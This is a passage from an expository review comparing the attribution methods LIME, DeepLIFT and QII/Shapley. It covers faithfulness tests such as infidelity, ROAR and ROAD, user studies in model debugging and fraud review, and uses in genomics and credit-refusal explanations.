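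Ancona and colleagues also show that two methods can disagree about an image without either being wrong. For a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle, while one-at-a-time removal did not. The background could get an attribution because its value in this experiment was not zero. A person might prefer the explanation from integrated gradients, since a zero has a hole in it. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels in the order each method ranked them, the ranking from one-at-a-time removal changed the output faster for the first 20 or so pixels. After that, the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect, because the background pixels in the middle mattered together even though no single one mattered much.

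The experiments did not include LIME. LIME fits its surrogate to predict the output when many features are missing at once, so with enough samples it should do well on a measure of this kind, especially for the values of n most common among its masks.

### Prediction errors on tabular data

*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME, DeepLIFT and sampled Shapley values on the same trained networks, using a measure called infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output when a row's features are changed and the change that the attributions predict. Lower scores are better. The scores depend on the scale of the output, so they are not comparable across datasets.

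The networks were multilayer perceptrons, which consist of fully connected layers, and were trained on seven tabular datasets. The table shows results for the smaller of two sizes of change. Both Shapley methods estimate the same kind of value, one by adding features in random orders and the other by regression.

| Dataset | DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Shapley values, random orders | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
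|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal reoffending) | 12.01 | 11.92 | 15.24 | 18.24 |
| Home-equity loans | 13.81 | 12.39 | 16.75 | 16.19 |
| Adult income | 27.58 | 27.60 | 31.57 | 28.72 |
| German credit | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.056 | 0.061 |
| Titanic survival | 4.82 | 5.17 | 5.30 | 5.31 |
| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 2.24 | 2.22 | 2.77 | 2.67 |
| Forest cover type | 616.1 | 577.8 | 655.8 | 647.2 |

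DeepLIFT had a lower error than LIME on all seven datasets. The gap ranged from 4% on the income data to a factor of about 2.5 on the German credit data. Shapley values from random orders beat DeepLIFT on four datasets, but by less than 1% on two of them. These three methods ranked the same for larger changes. LIME and both Shapley methods were more than ten times slower than a new method by Dejl and colleagues, which runs about as fast as other gradient-based methods.

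These results bear most directly on the choice between the three approaches for trained networks, although none of the methods tested was QII in its original form. Dejl and colleagues used zeros wherever a method needed a reference, whereas QII draws its replacement values from the data. The method in the Shapley column is closest to QII with a constant intervention.

The large gap between the two Shapley methods suggests that Kernel SHAP used too few samples. Both methods estimate the same values, so Kernel SHAP's higher error on every dataset is probably estimation error. LIME may also have used too few samples. The results are therefore stronger evidence that DeepLIFT is accurate for how little computation it needs than that LIME would remain less accurate with more samples.

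Dejl and colleagues repeated the comparison on FT-Transformers, a type of transformer for tabular data. They left out LIME and Kernel SHAP because of the computation involved. On the multilayer perceptrons, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had almost identical errors. On the transformers, integrated gradients had lower errors than DeepLIFT on six of the seven datasets, usually by only a few per cent. DeepLIFT also lost most of its advantage over gradient × input. On the COMPAS data, for example, the error was 1.080 for DeepLIFT and 1.085 for gradient × input, compared with 0.996 for integrated gradients and 0.995 for sampled Shapley values. This fits the result for the LSTM, because transformers also multiply activations together.

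The study is also relevant to choosing between Rescale and RevealCancel. Dejl and colleagues say two features conflict if one reverses the effect of the other. For example, in the unit ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), x₁ = 1 alone gives an output of 0.9, but adding x₂ = 1 reduces it to 0. With a reference of (0,0), the output at (1,1) is the same as the reference output, so Rescale attributes 0 to both inputs. RevealCancel attributes 0.45 to x₁ and −0.45 to x₂.

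Dejl and colleagues estimate that 49% of the units in their multilayer perceptrons and 30% of those in their transformers had conflicting inputs, based on how many stayed inactive despite nonzero inputs. Their new method has a setting, c, that controls how much of a cancelled effect the attributions include. On the home-equity data, the error was 14.52 with none of it (c = 0), 11.89 at c = 0.5 and 12.13 with all of it (c = 1). On the hospital records, the errors were 2.33, 2.16 and 2.50. Ignoring cancelled effects therefore loses information, but including them in full can add noise. Shrikumar and colleagues made a similar compromise for DNA by using RevealCancel in only one layer. Dejl and colleagues did not include RevealCancel in their comparison on real data, so its error on these networks is unknown.

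### Removing features and retraining

All these tests run the network on altered inputs, and a large change in output may only mean that those inputs differ from its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this problem on ImageNet in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of the original photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

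A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) calculates attributions for every image in the training and test sets, removes the highest-ranked pixels from each image, and trains a new network from scratch on the result. If the removed pixels contained important information, the new network should be less accurate. ROAR compares this result with those from removing random pixels and from removing pixels ranked by a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

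Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to three collections of photographs, of general objects, birds and food. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each condition. The gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than random removal at every level, although the same methods had appeared to work without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both calculate attributions for several noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of those attributions and VarGrad takes their variance.

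The original ROAR study did not test LIME or DeepLIFT, and it cautions against extending its results to other methods. However, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applies ROAR to Deep SHAP, which is based on DeepLIFT. On CIFAR-10, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation gave the same result, while removing the pixels chosen by four other methods lowered accuracy sooner.

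ROAR has flaws that particularly affect pixel-level methods such as DeepLIFT, so these results do not necessarily mean that DeepLIFT fails to find the important pixels in a photograph.

### What retraining measures instead

Retraining produces a different network from the one the attributions explain. This matters whenever the data contain the same information twice. In the earlier example of a lender with two identical columns for home ownership, the model used only the first, so a faithful attribution gives that column all the credit. If a tester deletes it and retrains, the new model can use the second column and lose no accuracy, so the faithful attribution gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for a sharp fall in accuracy once the last redundant feature is removed.

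Their own demonstration of ROAR has a related problem. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, an order they regard as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they reached the informative features. They conclude that only ROAR evaluated the ranking correctly.

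But the 16 features also share a common source of noise, and a linear model can use uninformative features to subtract it. In a two-feature version, x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where the label depends on z and η is noise. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers z exactly. On its own, x₂ carries no information about the label, yet the model relies on it as much as on x₁. At least part of the fall without retraining therefore correctly reflected the model's use of the "uninformative" features. Retraining hides this if the remaining features are enough to subtract the noise.

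*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a ROAR score can improve even as an attribution loses all its information about the model. In a simple case adapted from the proof, images have two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label equals the first pixel. Suppose a badly trained network relies on the second pixel. A faithful attribution ranks the second pixel highest, and a network retrained without that pixel is still 100% accurate. Another attribution ranks the first pixel highest regardless of the network, and retraining without that pixel gives only 50% accuracy. ROAR therefore scores the second attribution higher, although it contains no information about the network.

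The shape of the removed area causes a further problem. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network that detects whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so removal leaves a blank area where it was. The retrained network can use the position of the blank area to remain fully accurate, which gives the good attribution the worst possible score.

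They describe this with mutual information, written I. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the image after the gaps have been filled. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask, and the third is the part of that mask information that the filled image hides. In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels contain no information and the mask contains one bit. If the gap is visible, nothing is hidden and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the filling makes the gap invisible, the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the retrained network can only guess.

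Rong and colleagues therefore fill each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus some noise. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), also skips the retraining, because they found that it made little difference once the gaps were hard to detect. Skipping it saves up to 99% of the computation. ROAD also ranks methods more consistently than earlier tests, in which a method could do well when the most important pixels were removed first and badly when the least important were removed first.

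ROAD does not remove a bias towards smooth attributions, however. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before using them to choose pixels. Blurring uses neither the image nor the network, so it cannot add information about what the network does. They made 81 comparisons, covering three image collections, nine kinds of map and three removal levels:

| Test | Better score after a Gaussian blur | Better score after max pooling |
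|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

This is probably because neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble one another. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from those around them, but it cannot infer a whole missing region. Song and colleagues show this on photographs of 200 bird species by removing either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

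| Share of image removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A rectangle at a random position scores much better on ROAR than random pixels, although neither contains any information about the network. The experiment with Deep SHAP shows the same pattern, since the best-performing methods produce smooth maps and another method performed as well as they did once its maps were smoothed.

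As usually applied, ROAR and ROAD are unsuitable for comparing LIME with DeepLIFT on photographs. LIME's patches are connected regions, while DeepLIFT's highest attributions can be scattered over many pixels, so LIME would have an advantage even if both methods were equally faithful. A fairer test would add up DeepLIFT's attributions within each of LIME's patches, then remove whole patches in the order each method ranks them. The bias matters less for tabular data, where columns have no spatial arrangement, though ROAR's retraining still measures the information in the data rather than what the original network used.

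Removing features without retraining has the advantage of testing the network being explained. The results are most convincing when the altered inputs remain plausible, as they often do for digits, or when the methods rank the same under several kinds of replacement.

### Repeating and checking an explanation

LIME and sampled Shapley values vary between runs, which makes their explanations hard to rely on, however accurate they are on average. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions every time for a fixed reference.

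Lundberg and Lee measured this variation on two decision trees like those in their 2016 comparison of kernels. For each number of model calls, they estimated the attribution of one feature 200 times and recorded the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles. With the same number of calls, Kernel SHAP estimated the Shapley value more accurately than random orders did. Extra samples reduce the variation between LIME's runs but don't bring its values closer to the Shapley values, because LIME uses different weights.

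A rough calculation shows how many samples a stable ranking can take. Suppose LIME switches each image patch off with probability 1/2 and the kernel is wide enough to ignore. The coefficient of a patch is then roughly the average output with the patch on minus the average with it off. With n samples, its standard error is about

2s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the output that the surrogate leaves unexplained. If s is 0.1 and n is 1,000, the standard error is 0.006. Two patches with true coefficients of 0.020 and 0.015 would then come out in the wrong order in nearly three runs out of ten. To make the difference between them twice its standard error, LIME would need about 12,800 samples. Larger patches help because there are fewer of them and each tends to have a bigger effect. A user can check stability directly by running LIME several times and trusting only those differences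 that appear in every run.

DeepLIFT's attributions depend on the reference, and running it twice with the same reference does not measure how much. Rong and colleagues cite a study by Sturmfels and colleagues in which the results of integrated gradients, which also uses a reference, varied when the reference changed. When users average over random references, such as shuffled DNA sequences, the attributions also vary between runs, and this variation shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of references.

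Another check replaces some of a network's trained weights with random ones. This changes what the network computes, so a faithful attribution should change too. If a method's attribution map looks the same before and after, the method may only be tracing outlines in the image. LIME and QII pass a basic version of this check because they use only the network's outputs. DeepLIFT is partly protected by its summation-to-delta property, which requires the attributions to add up to the new difference between the output and the reference output.

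In the approval network, for example, the last weight is −1, and each input at (1,1) has an attribution of 1/2. If a random draw changes that weight to 2, the network becomes y = 1 + 2 ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). The output is now 3 at the reference and 1 at (1,1), and DeepLIFT gives each input −1. But the total attribution doesn't determine how the individual attributions change. In a deep image network, the pattern could stay similar while only its scale or sign changes, so the check still has to be run on the network in question.

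Methods can also explain the same prediction differently, and the available tests don't always settle which is better. According to Rong and colleagues, a study by Tomsett and colleagues found alarmingly low agreement between removal tests that don't retrain the network. A method's rank can therefore depend on which test its developers chose. When LIME and DeepLIFT disagree about an important prediction, a user can learn more by changing the disputed features in that input, alone and together, and running the network on the results. These direct tests also have limits, because people can build models to mislead explainers that rely on artificial inputs.

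## Evidence from users, genomics and lending

An attribution can describe a network accurately and still not help its user spot a faulty model, find the DNA letters that a protein binds to, or tell an applicant why a lender refused her. Most user studies have tested LIME, while DeepLIFT is used mainly in genomics. Datta and colleagues designed QII for decisions such as lending, but there is little public evidence of how well it works there.

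### Spotting a faulty classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people in 2016. Two used the classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism partly by irrelevant words such as "Posting". The researchers also trained a second version after removing many of those words by hand. The original scored higher than the cleaned version on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on web pages about the two subjects, which contain none of the newsgroups' quirks (57.3% against 69.0%). Choosing by the usual test accuracy would therefore have meant picking the classifier that did worse outside the newsgroups.

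In one experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared the two classifiers' explanations for six posts, with six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. Each of the four settings had 100 participants. Most chose correctly, and they did best when LIME produced the explanations and SP-LIME selected the posts. Most also chose correctly with the greedy method, which removes influential words one at a time, so much of the benefit may come from seeing any reasonable list of words.

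In another experiment, workers tried to improve the original classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each saw explanations for ten posts, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each person's deletions. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the 50 that followed, which produced 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages rose with each round. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three people with no machine-learning training, working in turn, could improve a classifier in about 11 minutes. Each series of three people removed about 200 words when the posts were selected with SP-LIME, compared with 157 when they were selected at random.

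In the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier got two wrong, calling a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

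| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no control group that saw the pictures a second time without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow anyway, or become suspicious because the researchers repeated the question. The fault was also easy to show with patches of an image and to recognise. All three experiments involved features that an ordinary person could see were irrelevant, but people can't judge most columns in a bank's database this way.

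### How people divide the credit

Lundberg and Lee asked people to produce attributions. In one task, 30 people read about a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They then divided the score of 2 between the fever and the cough. In the other task, 52 people divided a joint prize of $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The size of the prize depended only on the best result.

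The answers matched Shapley values much more closely than they matched LIME or DeepLIFT. For the sickness score, a symptom adds 5 if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is ½ × 5 + ½ × (−3) = 1. For the prize, the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The second man would have won $4 on his own, so he receives part of the prize even though the first man's score alone determines its size. A rule that gives all the credit to the largest input, as some software does for max pooling, would give the first man all $5.

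LIME's coefficients for the sickness score depend on its kernel. If all four combinations of symptoms have equal weight, each coefficient is 1, the same as the Shapley value. With weights of 1 for the full input, 0.5 for each single symptom and 0.25 for neither, each coefficient is −1/3. The negative sign makes sense because curing one of this patient's symptoms would raise her score from 2 to 5. But the coefficients don't show how to divide a score of 2 between the symptoms, which is what the participants had to decide.

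The comparison shows that Shapley values match many people's sense of a fair division. The task may have favoured them, because Shapley values were invented for problems like dividing a prize. The participants also knew the complete rule behind each score, whereas users of an explanation usually don't know how the model works.

### Predicting what a model will do

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 undergraduates who had studied computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks, one that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted income on the Adult data.

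In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the network's output, and predicted the output after a specific change to the input, first without an explanation and then with one.

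In the forward test, Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test questions because a LIME explanation includes the predicted probability, which would reveal the answer. They also chose the examples so that the network was wrong on half of them and students couldn't succeed by guessing the true label. The table shows the change in accuracy after students saw explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

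| Method | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor (rules that fix the prediction) | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype (similar known examples) | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary (edits that change the output) | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Average accuracy without explanations was 62.7% for the reviews and 70.7% for the income data. LIME produced the only clear improvement in this table, on the income data (p = 0.014). If the methods had no effect, ten independent comparisons would still have a 13% chance of producing at least one result that strong, so the finding is encouraging but needs repeating. Because the intervals are wide, the study also can't rule out useful effects for the other methods.

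One review shows a way LIME can fail. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but its prediction became negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME had given all five words in its explanation weights below 0.04, so nothing suggested that these changes would matter. LIME estimates the effect of deleting a word, so the coefficient for "human" doesn't show the effect of replacing it with "devoid".

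Students rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME had the highest average rating for both reviews (4.8) and income data (5.4), although it hardly helped students predict the network's output for reviews. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions, so asking users for their opinions is a poor substitute for testing their performance.

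### How accurate an explanation has to be

Differences in faithfulness matter to users only if they are large enough to affect what users learn. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 participants and artificial heatmaps of known accuracy. Each curve contained either a peak or a valley at a random position, hidden among random fluctuations of similar size. A simulated classifier labelled each curve according to which feature it contained, and a heatmap highlighted the feature's position. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more.

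The researchers made some heatmaps less accurate by shifting the highlighted region sideways. Guessing would give 50% correct answers.

| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, but the difference between 85% and 100% was too uncertain to interpret. A heatmap shows users where to look, but they still have to work out what is there. Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants scored close to chance, and only 14 of 51 correctly described the pattern that determined the label.

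If the same holds for real methods, the differences of a few per cent between DeepLIFT and sampled Shapley values on tabular networks may not matter to a reader, while larger errors could make an explanation useless. But heatmap overlap is measured on a different scale from the errors in those experiments, so the same thresholds don't apply.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants predicted an image classifier's output less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none.

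### Comparisons that include DeepLIFT

Few studies show people explanations from both LIME and DeepLIFT. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) did so in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, using convolutional networks that classified Amazon reviews and abstracts of scientific papers. They compared nine methods, including two that picked text at random, on three tasks:

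- Participants saw the words that two networks relied on and chose the more reasonable network. One of the two was deliberately worse, with an F1 score about 9 points lower on each dataset.
- Participants saw only the words that supported a confident prediction and guessed the predicted class.
- Participants saw the evidence for and against an uncertain prediction, along with its probability, and guessed the true class.

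A method gained 1 point for each confident correct answer and lost 1 point for each confident wrong one, while hesitant answers counted half as much. LIME used 5,000 samples per text, and DeepLIFT used a reference in which every word's embedding was zero. DeepLIFT appeared in two versions, one that highlighted single words and one that added up the attributions of short phrases.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that the methods differed in how well they served the three purposes, so a method that exposes a bad model may not help people decide uncertain cases. The phrase version also matters for a fair comparison, since a reader may understand "not good" better than separate scores for "not" and "good".

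*CoAX* (2026) examines how people interpret LIME and SHAP on three tabular datasets, but it pairs each dataset with only one type of model and one explanation method. A difference between LIME and SHAP could therefore come from the data or the model rather than the explanation method, which makes the study hard to use for choosing between the two.

None of these studies tested QII in its original form. People have seen explanations from related Shapley methods, but not QII's reports on the gap between two groups. Those reports are the QII output that differs most from anything LIME or DeepLIFT produces.

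### Decisions with a model's help

People usually need to make a decision with a model's help, not predict its output, so the relevant comparison is between seeing the prediction alone and seeing it with an explanation. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) found that predictions tended to improve people's decisions, but found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved them further. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants who made numerical guesses about images had an average error of 10.0 on their own and 8.4 with a model's prediction. Highlighting the pixels behind the prediction did not improve their guesses further, and the quality of the highlighting had little effect.

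Two studies tested professionals on their own work. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues worked with three fraud analysts who review online card payments. A random forest with 111 features gives each payment a risk score, and the analysts decide the cases in the uncertain middle range. In the study, they first saw only the payment data, then the score as well, and finally also the six most important features according to LIME, TreeSHAP (a fast Shapley method for decision trees) or TreeInterpreter (a simpler method for trees).

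The analysts were most accurate without the model. Seeing its score made them faster but less accurate. Adding explanations restored some of the lost accuracy, but that improvement was not statistically significant. The researchers had also changed the task so that half of the payments were fraudulent.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, and used 500 payments for each condition. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

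Their main measure was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the shop. A missed fraud cost three times the payment's value. A blocked honest payment cost 0.8 times its value, because half of such customers would pay another way and a few would never return. Missing one fraud therefore cost as much as blocking almost four honest payments of the same size.

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time per payment, 2022 |
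|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| With random features | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant features | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

In the second study, none of the real explanations significantly improved on the score alone, and as a group they made the analysts slower. Random features did about as well as real explanations. Analysts had the highest accuracy with LIME but also lost the most revenue. They caught 39% of the frauds, compared with 49% with the score alone. Accuracy is misleading here because someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time. The revenue differences were not statistically significant,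 so they don't show that LIME is worse than the other methods.

The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% when they saw only the score. They gave the fake explanations low ratings, so they could tell something was wrong, but this made no difference to their results.

LIME's explanations may have been too uniform to help analysts judge individual payments, even if they were faithful to the model. Across the payments in the first study, LIME used only 34 of the 111 features, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. TreeSHAP used 89 features and TreeInterpreter 107. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), which replaces the analysts with simulated users, suggests that the uniformity of LIME's explanations is why it did worse at separating fraudulent from legitimate payments.

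Both studies are limited because they involved three people and one model, which was not a neural network. All the explanations came after the other stages, with the fake ones last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore them. The second study is still the stronger evidence about practical value because it used real costs and separated the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of showing any explanation.

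### DNA: many sequences, many letters

Fraud analysts use explanations to understand a model's decision, whereas biologists often train a network to learn about the data from the patterns it detects. Nobody can tell by looking at a thousand letters of DNA which ones a protein binds to, so the attributions are the result of the study.

BPNet, a convolutional network from 2021, takes 1,000 letters of DNA and predicts how strongly certain proteins bind at each position. Its successor ChromBPNet takes 2,114 letters and predicts how accessible the DNA is to proteins, after separating out the distortions that the laboratory enzyme introduces. Both produce a profile of values, but DeepLIFT explains one number at a time, so researchers usually apply it to a weighted sum of the profile's logits. The weights are the predicted probabilities, held fixed, so positions with strong predicted signals count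 most.

DeepLIFT suits this work because it takes much less computation than the obvious alternative, in silico mutagenesis, which changes every letter to each of the three others and runs the network again each time. For ChromBPNet's 2,114-letter input, mutagenesis takes 3 × 2,114 = 6,342 passes per sequence, while DeepLIFT with 20 shuffled references takes about 20 forward and 20 backward passes. For 100,000 sequences, mutagenesis takes about 634 million passes and DeepLIFT about 4 million. LIME with 5,000 samples would have little more than two samples per letter, far too few for stable coefficients on single letters.

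The number of sequences matters because an explanation of one sequence is weak evidence. The program TF-MoDISco collects the stretches with high attributions from all the sequences, aligns them and groups similar ones into motifs. This averaging usually removes random errors in individual sequences, but it leaves systematic errors, such as those from a rule that always gives too little credit to one of two cooperating motifs.

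The BPNet researchers tested some of their findings in living mouse stem cells. They used CRISPR gene editing to change a few DNA letters inside motifs, then measured binding again. The results supported the network's prediction that some proteins help others bind without being helped as much in return. This is stronger evidence than a removal test because it checks a claim about biology, not only about the network. But it doesn't isolate DeepLIFT's contribution, because the researchers got their predictions for the edited sequences by running the network on them, and another attribution method might have pointed to the same motifs.

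SQUID, published in 2024, applies LIME's idea of a fitted surrogate to DNA. Its surrogate can apply a nonlinear curve to the sum of the letters' effects and allow for noise that varies with the size of the output.

A small example shows why the curve helps. Suppose three motifs each add 2 to a hidden sum s, and the output is the sigmoid σ(s). With all three, s is 6 and the output is 0.998. Removing one motif lowers the output by 0.016, while removing all three lowers it by 0.498. A straight-line surrogate can't fit both effects, but one that includes the sigmoid can recover an effect of 2 for each motif. DeepLIFT could also recover these effects by explaining s directly, if s were a unit in the network. SQUID estimates the curve from the outputs, so it needs only black-box access.

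In tests on several genomic networks, SQUID's developers found that it gave more consistent motifs across the genome than established attribution methods and better predicted the effects of single-letter variants. SQUID has to run the network many times for each sequence, so it makes most sense for a close study of a few regions, and DeepLIFT for a first pass over the whole genome.

AlphaGenome, a sequence model that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, reads up to a million DNA letters and combines convolutions with a transformer. Its developers explain predictions by in silico mutagenesis over a short window, which needs no special rules for attention layers. A user can estimate the effect of a known mutation without any attribution method by running the model on both versions of the sequence and subtracting one output from the other. Changing letters one at a time can still miss motifs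 that substitute for one another, for the same reason that removing one input fails in the approval network.

### Reasons for refusing credit

QII was built for settings like lending. A credit model may use a few dozen inputs that an applicant can understand, and the lender's records of other applicants can supply the replacement values. An applicant asks about one decision, while a regulator may ask why the approval rates of two groups differ. QII uses the same calculation for both questions and changes only the quantity of interest. For the regulator's question, LIME and DeepLIFT would first have to explain many individual decisions.

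Carnegie Mellon University announced QII in *Transparency reports make AI decision-making accountable* (2016), giving a rejected loan application as a typical case. It proposed that companies use QII to check their own systems and that regulators use it to look for discrimination. The researchers were then still seeking industrial partners to try it on systems in operation. Two of them, Datta and Sen, later co-founded Truera, which sold model-testing software with explanations based on QII. This shows that the method found commercial use, but not that its explanations made lending better or fairer.

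In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal but doesn't prescribe an attribution method. The official commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons from a points-based score. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

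These are two choices of reference population, and they can give different reasons. Suppose an applicant's score has two parts:

| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 30 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 28 | 33 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 45 |

The rejected applicant is 8 points short on income and 3 on credit history compared with applicants who only just passed, so income is the main reason for her rejection. Compared with all applicants, she is 10 points short on income and 15 on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. When a score is a sum of points, each feature's Shapley value is the negative of its shortfall. Shapley QII extends this comparison to neural networks, where features interact, and the lender can draw replacement values from either group.

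The choice of comparison group should depend on what the applicant is meant to learn. Comparing her with people who only just passed comes closer to showing what separated her from approval. Neither comparison guarantees that improving the top-ranked feature would change the decision, because an attribution does not measure how sensitive the output is to changes in that feature.

In a 2025 case about an automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. A lender can work this out by running the model on changed inputs, without LIME, QII or DeepLIFT.

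Independent testing of commercial tools is rare. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, and Stanford researchers tested several companies' explanation tools and open-source methods on consumer credit models. Their study, first published in 2022, found that some tools could reliably identify features behind a model's refusals, but quality varied and no tool was best in every test. These findings support careful use of attributions for refusal notices. Many of the tools were based on Shapley values, but the study does not provide evidence about QII as Datta and colleagues defined it.

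A gap between men and women can remain even when gender has no influence, as it did in the classifiers trained without gender. An auditor checking for discrimination therefore has to measure the gap itself, and can then use QII to see which columns produce it.
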